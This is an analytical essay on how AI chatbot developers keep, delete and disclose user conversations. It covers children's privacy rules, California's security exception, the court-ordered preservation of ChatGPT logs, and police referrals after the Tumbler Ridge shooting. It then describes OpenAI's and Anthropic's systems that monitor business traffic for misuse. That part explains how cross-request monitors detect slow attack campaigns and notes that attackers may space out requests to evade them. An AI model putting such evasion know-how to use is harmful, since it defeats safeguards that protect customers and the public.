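Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on whether they were true. It agreed to pay a civil penalty of $25 million. The complaint put its annual revenue at more than $380 billion, which means Amazon took in that amount about every 35 minutes. The other terms probably mattered more. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon must:

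- identify child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's data within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child returns;
- delete voice recordings, transcripts and location data when a user asks, and a child's data when a parent asks;
- stop using data to create or improve any product or model once it has processed the deletion;
- explain publicly why it keeps the data and how users can request deletion;
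- run a privacy programme for location data for 20 years.

Under the order, Amazon may keep using any model it built before it processed the deletion, so a parent can stop only future training on a child's voice. The order also exempts recordings and transcripts that Amazon can no longer reasonably link to a person.

The deletion clause has no exception for security. Amazon had not claimed to keep the recordings for that purpose, so the case did not test whether a safety reason would have justified keeping them. Samuel Levine, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, took a broad view: "COPPA does not allow companies to keep children's data forever for any reason". COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, covers children under 13.

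### Security and the children's privacy rule

When the FTC revised the rule that implements COPPA, many businesses and trade groups asked it to confirm that they could keep children's data indefinitely for purposes such as security and preventing fraud and abuse. The FTC declined in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), saying that companies could set a reasonable retention period for any of those purposes but could not keep the data indefinitely.

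The revised rule requires companies to publish a written retention policy that states why they collect children's data, why their business needs to keep it and when they will delete it. Some businesses objected that publishing the policy could help attackers, but the FTC found no persuasive evidence of that. The FTC also dropped a proposed ban on keeping data for a "secondary purpose", explaining that a company may have several purposes as long as it discloses each one. According to Jones Day's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule* (2025), companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply.

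The rule applies to a chatbot if the developer aims it at children or actually knows that a particular user is under 13. For those users, the developer would have to specify how long it will keep chats. An open-ended right to keep them for "safety and security reasons", which OpenAI reserves in its consumer terms, would not be enough.

A parent can also demand deletion at any time, and the rule generally allows the company to respond by ending the child's access to the service. A developer that cannot run a chatbot safely without a log can therefore lawfully stop providing it to a child whose parent refuses one. Anthropic gives business customers a similar choice with its most capable models, although giving up a tool needed for work may be harder for an adult than giving up a smart speaker is for a child.

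### Changing a promise after collecting the data

For adults, the FTC relies mainly on what a company has promised. In 2023 it settled with 1Health, a DNA-testing company previously called Vitagene, which had rewritten its privacy policy to allow sharing data with more kinds of businesses, including the data of customers who had already sent in their DNA. Announcing the settlement, the FTC said that the law bars companies from "unilaterally applying material privacy policy changes to previously collected data". It noted in later guidance that it had called the change unfair even though 1Health had not yet put it into practice. The settlement requires the company to get customers' express consent for future uses and disclosures of genetic data.

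The FTC extended the warning to AI companies in a blog post on 13 February 2024, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024). As quoted in the National Law Review, the agency said it may be unfair or deceptive to adopt "more permissive data practices" and tell consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". Its examples of such practices were sharing consumers' data with third parties and using it to train AI.

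Suppose a developer promises to delete unflagged chats after 30 days, then decides in December that it needs 90. It can apply the longer period to chats that begin after it has told users about the change. Applying it to November's chats would break the promise under which people wrote them, even if the safety reason is good. Anthropic's 30-day rule for covered models was easier to justify because storage began only after a customer had switched it on. Anthropic would have a weaker case if it used its broader July 2026 exception to train on flagged chats it had collected under the January policy.

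Courts have not tested the FTC's position much, because it comes largely from settlements and guidance. The agency's current leadership may also be less demanding about retention. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation criticised the FTC's 2026 settlement with Kochava, a data broker, for leaving out an explicit ban on indefinite retention. However, *FTC, SEC Scrutiny Raises Stakes for AI Data Disclosures* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported growing legal exposure for businesses whose descriptions of their data practices do not match how their systems work.

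### California's exception for security

California's law is closer to Europe's. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them (Civil Code section 1798.105). Under subsection (d), one ground for refusing is that the business needs the data to help ensure "security and integrity", but only to the extent that its use of the data is reasonably necessary and proportionate for that purpose.

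The law defines "security and integrity" broadly, to cover detecting security incidents, resisting malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions, helping to prosecute the people responsible, and protecting people's physical safety. This definition fits a misuse-monitoring log better than the GDPR's recital on network security does.

The table applies the exception to Amazon's purpose and to some of the reasons an AI developer might give. California's courts and regulators do not appear to have ruled on a chatbot log, so the answers are predictions.

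| Reason for refusing to delete | Does the security exception cover it? |
|---|---|
| Improving Alexa's speech recognition | No, because better speech recognition is a product improvement |
| Investigating a confirmed attempt at fraud | Yes, for as long as the investigation reasonably takes |
| Searching all recent chats for slow campaigns | Possibly, for a short period that the developer can justify |
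| Keeping a flagged chat after a reviewer has cleared it | Probably not, because the security need has ended |
| Enforcing a rule against legal content, such as explicit fiction | Probably not, unless the user was also acting maliciously or deceptively |
| Training a general-purpose model | No |

Amazon might have relied on a different exception, for internal uses the customer would reasonably expect. That argument would have been weak for transcripts, since Amazon had told parents they could delete them.

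California's regulations also require a business that refuses a deletion request under an exception to explain why, delete everything the exception does not cover, and use the remaining data only for the purpose that justified keeping it. If the nurse with the flagged question about a sedative lived in California, a developer that kept her chat for security could not use it to make its chatbot more fluent.

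But the exceptions also include complying with a legal obligation, such as a court order in a dispute that doesn't involve her.

### The order to preserve deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission, and other publishers later brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence of how often it reproduced or replaced their journalism. OpenAI was deleting some of those outputs every day because users had asked it to or because its usual retention period had ended.

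On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling pre-trial matters in the New York case, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The publishers were concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation. If so, the remaining chats would understate how often this happened. OpenAI called this speculation.

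According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, and the judge confirmed the exclusion of Enterprise at a hearing on 27 May. API customers using ZDR were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their prompts and answers.

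Consumers could not prevent their chats from being preserved by turning off training or deleting them. OpenAI moved the preserved data to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and said it would use the data only to meet legal obligations.

OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users. It asked Wang to reconsider and appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, but neither lifted the order that summer. Users also objected, and one asked to join the case, arguing that the order created a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang denied the request in June 2025, reasoning that a private company was keeping data it already held, for the limited purposes of a lawsuit, and that a court is not a law enforcement agency.

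Her answer is fair but incomplete. Preserving a chat does not give the government or the publishers a copy, but the user still lost the deletion he had chosen, and his conversation was kept indefinitely, where it could be stolen or demanded later. The EU Court of Justice treats storage and access as separate intrusions for much the same reason.

The order was particularly problematic for European users, because an American court order does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. OpenAI could have relied on the GDPR's exception for legal claims, but it would have struggled to show that a copyright suit in New York required keeping every deleted chat in Europe.

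OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. It also no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In October it still held some other users' data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. Someone in Chicago who deleted a chat on 1 June 2025 would normally have expected it to be gone by 1 July, but OpenAI could still have had it in the autumn.

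### Twenty million chats for the publishers

The publishers also wanted to read actual conversations. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). It had proposed a sample of 20 million logs with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). It later offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

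Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that, in her view, OpenAI had failed to explain how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already restricted what the publishers could do with the logs. In December she declined to reconsider, because OpenAI had raised no new facts. Chats that never mention a newspaper, which a search for the publishers' names would have missed, were also relevant because they help show what people use ChatGPT for and how common copying is.

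Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents". A district judge reviewing this kind of order asks only whether it was clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance. He rejected OpenAI's comparison of the chats to secretly wiretapped phone calls because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also saw no rule that a court must choose the least intrusive form of disclosure.

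European law differs most sharply on that last point, because its necessity test favours the less intrusive method. The New York court had to decide only whether the demand was relevant and proportionate. The argument that users share their words voluntarily is also rather weak. The nurse chooses to share hers with a chatbot, but she does not agree to let a newspaper's lawyers read them, and a patient she describes has not shared anything with the chatbot.

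The safeguards reduce the risk. OpenAI removed identifying details, the protective order limits use of the logs to the lawsuit, and most conversations will not be in the sample. But the risk to a frequent user is higher than the sample's size suggests. If a company picks one conversation in a thousand at random, someone with 1,000 conversations has about a 63% chance of having at least one included. Removing her name may not help much if the conversation reveals where she works and what happened to her there.

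OpenAI said the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, which was before the preservation order, so the publishers did not receive the deleted chats that OpenAI had been forced to keep in 2025. This casts some doubt on whether OpenAI needed to preserve every deleted chat for more than four months. A random sample of deletions could have shown whether users were disproportionately deleting chats that copied news articles, and would have exposed far fewer people.

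### The dispute in 2026

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that the accusations included deleting ChatGPT conversation logs and concealing for two years that OpenAI had tools to search its training data and outputs for the publishers' content. OpenAI has argued that the deletions protected users' privacy.

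The main copyright question was also still open. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a summary judgment, in which a judge decides issues without a trial.

American courts can penalise a company for losing electronic evidence it should have preserved, though the harshest penalties require proof that it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The duty to preserve can begin before anyone files a lawsuit, once the company should reasonably expect one. A developer that routinely deletes logs after 30 days is therefore in a reasonable legal position until that point. After that, it may be penalised for continuing to delete them, even if it is following its own privacy policy.

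### When a safety log becomes evidence

The preservation order in the New York case covered the 30-day logs of API traffic that OpenAI kept to catch people misusing its models, so those logs became potential evidence about newspaper articles.

The order also increased the amount of text OpenAI stored, because it barred the company from deleting logs for 136 days from 13 May. By the end, a log that should have held 30 days of a customer's prompts could have held 166 days' worth. A customer that had accepted the log because it was short could have had more than five times as much text in storage as it agreed to.

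Anthropic has promised to use text from its covered models only for safety. A customer could hold the company to that promise if it trained a new Claude model on the text, but the promise does not bind a judge who finds the text relevant to someone else's lawsuit. Encryption does not prevent disclosure either if the developer holds the keys, because a court can order the developer to produce readable copies. This may differ if the customer stores the logs or controls the keys.

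A misuse-monitoring log could attract more lawsuits than ordinary chat history because it can contain flags, reviewers' notes and account decisions, all linked to identifiable people. A company whose data was stolen with a chatbot's help would want to know what the developer had seen and when. A user who claims the developer banned her unfairly might want to know this too, and her lawyers could ask how the developer treated other people who wrote similar things.

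This does not justify letting companies destroy evidence. If users' deletions could erase all trace of what a chatbot had produced, people it had harmed would struggle to prove it, and developers would have an incentive to call every deletion a privacy measure. Developers should instead treat court demands as a foreseeable risk of keeping a log when they decide what to store. That risk is low for a classifier score without text, but two years of flagged conversations with names attached could expose a great many people who did nothing wrong.

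A developer can't honestly tell customers that nobody will ever use a safety log for anything else. It could instead promise to oppose broad demands, to offer a court a sample or de-identified text before offering whole accounts, and to tell affected users about an order when it is allowed to. OpenAI challenged the preservation order and told users about it publicly on 5 June 2025, just over three weeks after it began keeping their deleted chats.

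## Reports from chat logs to the police

Courts can order a developer to hand over chats, but a developer can also report them to the police voluntarily. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for breaking its rules on violence but chose not to report her chats to the police. She killed eight people the following February. Victims' families, survivors and the government of British Columbia are now suing the company.

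### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

OpenAI's software had flagged her account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff then reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not report her, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". At that time, OpenAI referred users to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, 1News (2026) reported.

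The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen of the company's employees had debated whether to act, and that some of them saw signs of real violence.

After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. Once Van Rootselaar's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for spotting banned users who come back had missed her.

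### How OpenAI changed its threshold

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI now used more flexible criteria and would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. Reviewers can refer a user to the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and regular checks on how sensitive its automated flags are.

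OpenAI's formal standard for notifying police has hardly changed. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company still does so when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the amount of evidence reviewers need to reach that conclusion has changed. They read a flagged chat in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and send a small number of cases for deeper investigation.

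According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT steers people who want to hurt themselves towards help, while plans to hurt others go to human reviewers, who can involve the police.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria increased the number. It plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. The most useful addition to those reports would be the number of referrals that led police to a real danger.

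Police also ask developers for user data. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* with newer figures from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account data without content | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as chats | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

In an emergency request, police ask for data without the usual legal process because someone may be in danger. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten such requests it received in late 2025, which suggests it checks them. Google's policy also allows disclosure if the company reasonably believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm.

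Anthropic has also voluntarily reported Claude conversations to police. In the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counted two such reports within six weeks, one of them involving an alleged threat against the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

### What Canada has done since

Four ministers and a parliamentary secretary questioned OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February. In March the government introduced Bill C-22, which would help police obtain data from foreign technology companies through a court. The bill would not require AI companies to report anyone, as Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) pointed out.

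Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require a new commission to issue guidelines on when chatbot companies should notify the RCMP, according to the text published by the Parliament of Canada. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the danger need not be imminent. However, the commission would be issuing only guidelines, and under the bill, companies would not have to search proactively for harmful content.

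Large chatbot companies would also have to tell the commission what criteria, if any, they use for police reports and how many reports they make. The bill would require social media companies to preserve violent extremist content for a year after removing it and then destroy it, but it sets no such period for chatbots.

The bill had not become law when the justice minister tabled an assessment of it in October. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

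Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said in March that the law could protect people from imminent harm and still protect privacy, if it included "appropriate thresholds". In May, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (Dufresne, 2026) announced findings that criticised how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, but that investigation began in 2023 and did not address police referrals. Canada's federal privacy law already lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, so OpenAI could legally have told the police if it had recognised the danger.

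Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California, and *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported 30 more in September from school staff and students. British Columbia then sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that any legal action belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The court has not decided whether the company had a duty to warn anyone.

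On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts disclosure of users' communications. Corley found the privacy argument vague and noted that the province opposed sealing. She ordered most of the chats to be made public on 8 December but withheld advice on making weapons and explosives.

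### Whether longer retention would have helped

Keeping more chats for longer would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to report the conversations to the police. Its software had already flagged them, and its staff had read them and judged the danger too uncertain to report.

The preservation order in the *New York Times* case had also suspended most deletions from May to September 2025. No public evidence suggests that Van Rootselaar had opted out of storage. The Van Rootselaar case therefore offers little support for overriding deletion requests or zero data retention (ZDR).

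It does support keeping some records of people reviewers have already found dangerous. A good record of banned users might have exposed the second account, although OpenAI has not explained why its existing system failed.

OpenAI would also have needed the flagged text to recheck its recent bans for violence under the looser criteria. Such a check might have led it to report Van Rootselaar in time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so at least some of that work came before the shooting.

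This is a good reason to keep chats for some months after a reviewer confirms violent misuse, but only then.

### The case for reporting more

Police, unlike a developer, can visit a user, check whether he owns a gun and warn the person he has threatened. A developer can ban him, but he can open another account or use another company's chatbot.

IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on USA Today's reporting, describes a Florida case in which OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI. He first told ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026, then described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May.

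The officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning as well as anger. The woman had also saved threatening messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation under a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction.

The user's messages over two months showed an escalation that the last few messages alone might not have shown. This supports reading an account's earlier chats once a reviewer has found a serious threat. It is weaker support for keeping chats that users have deleted, because the reports do not suggest that this user had deleted any.

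### The case against

Most people who write violent things to a chatbot will never attack anyone. They may be writing fiction, venting about a boss or asking about the news. The following hypothetical numbers show the effect a looser threshold can have.

Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts flagged for violence, and 20 of the users would carry out an attack. A strict rule for reporting users to the police requires a target, a means and a date, while a looser rule accepts general signs of danger.

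| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 5 | 15 |
| Other people reported | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that concern a future attacker | 1 in 11 | About 1 in 68 |

Under the looser rule, the police find ten more attackers and visit 950 more people. If each visit is a calm conversation, many people would accept that tradeoff. But if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, the report can get someone killed. The additional reports also take up police time, so officers might reach the 15 real attackers more slowly.

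Reviewers have only the user's words as evidence. The Florida man told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His threats were serious either way, but a novelist's first-person draft could contain the same claims.

A mistaken report is also harder to undo than a mistaken ban. OpenAI can restore a banned account after a successful appeal, but it cannot take back information the police have already read, and they may keep their own record of the suspicion.

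Reporting chats to the police can also discourage people from disclosing violent thoughts. Someone who does not want to act on such thoughts may describe them to a chatbot because he is too ashamed to tell a doctor. If he expects a police visit, he may tell nobody, and the chatbot can't direct him to help. OpenAI's separate treatment of self-harm reduces this problem for suicidal users who know about it, but not for a frightened parent who has thought about hurting a child.

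The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes a similar argument about self-censorship and adds that the bill would expose chats to police review. The claim about police review goes too far. If a user expresses an intention to kill, the bill would require the chatbot to interrupt her and direct her to a crisis service where she can reach a person, but that clause does not require the company to send the chat to anyone.

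On balance, the evidence supports reporting users to the police somewhat more readily, provided trained staff have first read the whole context. It does not support automatic reports or a legal penalty for every missed threat. A company facing such a penalty would protect itself by reporting almost everyone, as banks tend to do with suspicious payments.

### The American duty to report child abuse images

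American law does require providers to report one kind of content. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The provider must then preserve the contents of the report for one year, a requirement Congress increased from 90 days in 2024. It may keep the material longer to help combat online child sexual exploitation.

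OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that a report can include the illegal content and information about the user and the victim. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Its later referrals to law enforcement averaged just over two a day. Several reports can concern the same user or image, so the number of people reported is lower than the number of reports.

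OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) cites this duty to explain why the company keeps flagged images even under ZDR. But the law requires a report only once the provider actually knows about the material, and it expressly does not require providers to search for it. OpenAI chooses to scan, and it keeps flagged images so that a person can check whether there is anything to report.

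That choice is easy to defend because the images are illegal to possess and software can recognise many of them by matching them against known material. If the reviewer finds that a photograph is innocent, OpenAI makes no report and the one-year rule doesn't apply. OpenAI should then delete the image at once, because ZDR customers have agreed to an exception only for abuse material.

Even in this narrow category, companies make serious mistakes. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A paediatric nurse who uploads a clinical photograph to a chatbot could also be reported and lose their account.

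It is also somewhat unclear whether the duty covers chatbots. The statute defines providers by the same categories of service as the Stored Communications Act, and Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that this act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that it can't apply, but if a later court ruled that it can't, OpenAI might have to treat its reports of abuse images as voluntary too.

### The EU's temporary scanning rule

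The EU permits scanning for child sexual abuse material but does not yet require it. A temporary regulation from 2021 lets messaging and webmail services look for this material and for attempts to groom children, as an exception to the EU's rules on confidential communications. The regulation lapsed in April 2026, but a renewal in July put it back in force until 2028.

The original text of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 lets a service store data from the scanning only when it has identified suspected abuse. The service may keep the data to report the case, block the account, create a digital fingerprint of the image, let the user seek redress or answer police requests. It may keep the data only as long as those purposes strictly require, and for no more than 12 months after identifying the suspected abuse. A person must confirm newly discovered material before the service reports it.

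These rules, like the EU's other rules on confidential communications, probably do not cover an ordinary chatbot, but they show the conditions the EU has set for letting companies scan private messages.

| Point | EU scanning rule | OpenAI's monitoring for violence |
|---|---|---|
| What the company looks for | One defined type of crime | Possible violence, as the company's own rules define it |
| What it may store | Suspected abuse only | Consumer chats generally, with deleted ones kept for up to 30 days or longer for safety |
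| Longest period | 12 months | No published maximum |
| Human check before a report | Required for new material | Company policy |

OpenAI could adopt the first three limits for violent threats without waiting for a law.

### Whether a company can claim crime prevention as its own interest

In Europe, a developer that voluntarily keeps chats for the police also needs a legal ground under the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice considered this issue in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided on 4 July 2023. Germany's competition authority had barred Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data about their activity on other websites and apps unless they consented. A German court asked whether Meta could justify this on other grounds, including its wish to share information with law enforcement.

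The court held that preventing, detecting and prosecuting crime cannot, in principle, be a legitimate interest of a private company like Meta, because it is unrelated to the company's economic and commercial activity. Meta could process data for that purpose if a legal obligation made it objectively necessary. The company also could not rely on protecting people's lives "in a purely abstract and preventive manner".

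The judgment would rule out a developer's plan to store everyone's conversations in case the police later want them. It does not rule out a log aimed at misuse of the developer's own product, but a user's confession to a crime that didn't involve the chatbot is less closely connected to such misuse.

The judgment also does not stop a developer from reporting a threat it has found. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a developer has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities in individual cases. If a life is in danger, the developer can also rely on vital interests, because the threat is no longer abstract.

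European law treats reporting a chat to the police separately from retaining chat logs. If a reviewer at OpenAI reads a Dublin user's plan to shoot his colleagues, the company can send it to the Irish police immediately. But it cannot keep every other Irish user's chats for an extra year in case the police someday want one of them.

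## Monitoring when the developer does not hold the logs

A developer can report a chat to the police or hand it to a court only if it has a readable copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have each introduced a system for business customers that looks for misuse across many requests without giving the developer's staff a readable copy. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, and opened a public beta in late November.

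### How a request passes through OpenAI's system

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what PSP should catch. Someone asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or which security tools can detect it (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Suppose a thief with a stolen access key asks these questions through the hospital's account, the first on Monday and the second on Thursday.

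On Monday, OpenAI's existing safety software checks the exchange in isolation and finds nothing wrong. OpenAI keeps no copy, and the prompt and answer go into storage that the hospital controls. On Thursday, an automated system examines the two exchanges together and flags a possible attack. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, while the hospital receives the full alert and can look up both conversations in its own systems.

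OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot open the conversations, even after a flag. If the questions came from a security firm that the hospital hired to test its network, the hospital can appeal and choose to share the relevant text.

The appeal is the weakest part of the design for customers with confidential information. To prove that a flag was wrong, the hospital may have to disclose the text that zero data retention (ZDR) kept from OpenAI. It could often send a redacted extract or its contract with the security firm instead. But a law firm whose client's confidential memo triggered a flag might have no evidence it could lawfully share.

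OpenAI also announced a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both versions, OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material for manual review.

OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Both appear to have happened by early November, when OpenAI listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing in its developer documentation and referred customers to an appendix of the paper. Customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The early testers included Microsoft, which had restricted its staff's use of Fable 5 over data retention, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

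The documentation also describes a less protective option, Private Retention with PSP (formerly "Eyes Off"). This is the encrypted log that OpenAI can impose by withdrawing ordinary ZDR for a particular model. For at least two API services, OpenAI may use it to keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. OpenAI's description does not mention customer-held keys, and without them a court could still obtain the text.

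### How Anthropic's system works

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a business can store its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this traffic, adding new requests as the oldest ones drop out. The systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials.

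When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "safety case". *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or feed it into the software it already uses for security alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to check its own log to see what the user wrote.

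Anthropic and its cloud partners do not keep a copy of the text once it has moved to the customer's storage, and they do not use it to train models or classifiers. Anthropic's consumer terms, by contrast, allow the company to train safety models on flagged chats.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves the provider's environment. This is a considerable change for Google's customers, because in July Google Cloud did not encrypt its ordinary abuse-monitoring logs with customers' keys, and its employees could review flagged prompts. Microsoft's Foundry service did not yet support EFS when the beta opened.

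Customers have to turn on three parts of EFS separately: their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A hospital that moved its log to its own storage but forgot to turn on fully automated review could still face human review by Anthropic.

Anthropic has not clearly stated how much history its software examines. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that customers would have to keep the same 30 days of data as under the June rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the length of the rolling window, which could be shorter than 30 days. Keeping the length secret makes it harder for an attacker to space out requests to avoid detection, but customers then cannot judge whether they need to store a full month of text.

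### The temporary exception and who remains outside it

Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and later 5.2 with ordinary ZDR while it rolled out EFS. It limited this exception to a customer's internal business applications. The hospital could use the exception for the tool that drafts patient letters, but normally not for a public chatbot. Some companies with products built on Claude can pass the exception on to their eligible business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic.

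The exception does not cover the Mythos models. Anthropic decides who is eligible and can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. The request form for the permanent system, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, stated that applying did not guarantee access.

Before the beta opened, AWS told its eligible Bedrock customers that the exception would end on 31 December 2026. After that, it planned to keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days, with the option for customers to use their own storage and keys under EFS. Businesses that do not qualify remain under the ordinary 30-day rule.

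### The two systems compared

The table describes PSP as used with ZDR, and EFS with all three optional parts turned on.

| Point | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer controls access to its storage | The customer |
| What the software reads | Prompts and outputs across related requests | Prompts and outputs in a rolling window |
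| What the developer's staff see | The alert's category and severity | No prompts or outputs |
| Who acts on a flag | The customer investigates; OpenAI decides whether to enforce its rules | The customer's staff investigate |
| Who pays | OpenAI's announcement gives no price; the customer provides the storage | Anthropic charges nothing; the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers |

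Customers also pay for the staff who investigate alerts. Suppose a bank sends 3 million requests a month and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. At 20 minutes each, the 300 false alerts would take 100 hours a month to check. A large bank already employs people who can do this, but a small clinic may not.

### What changes when the customer stores the log

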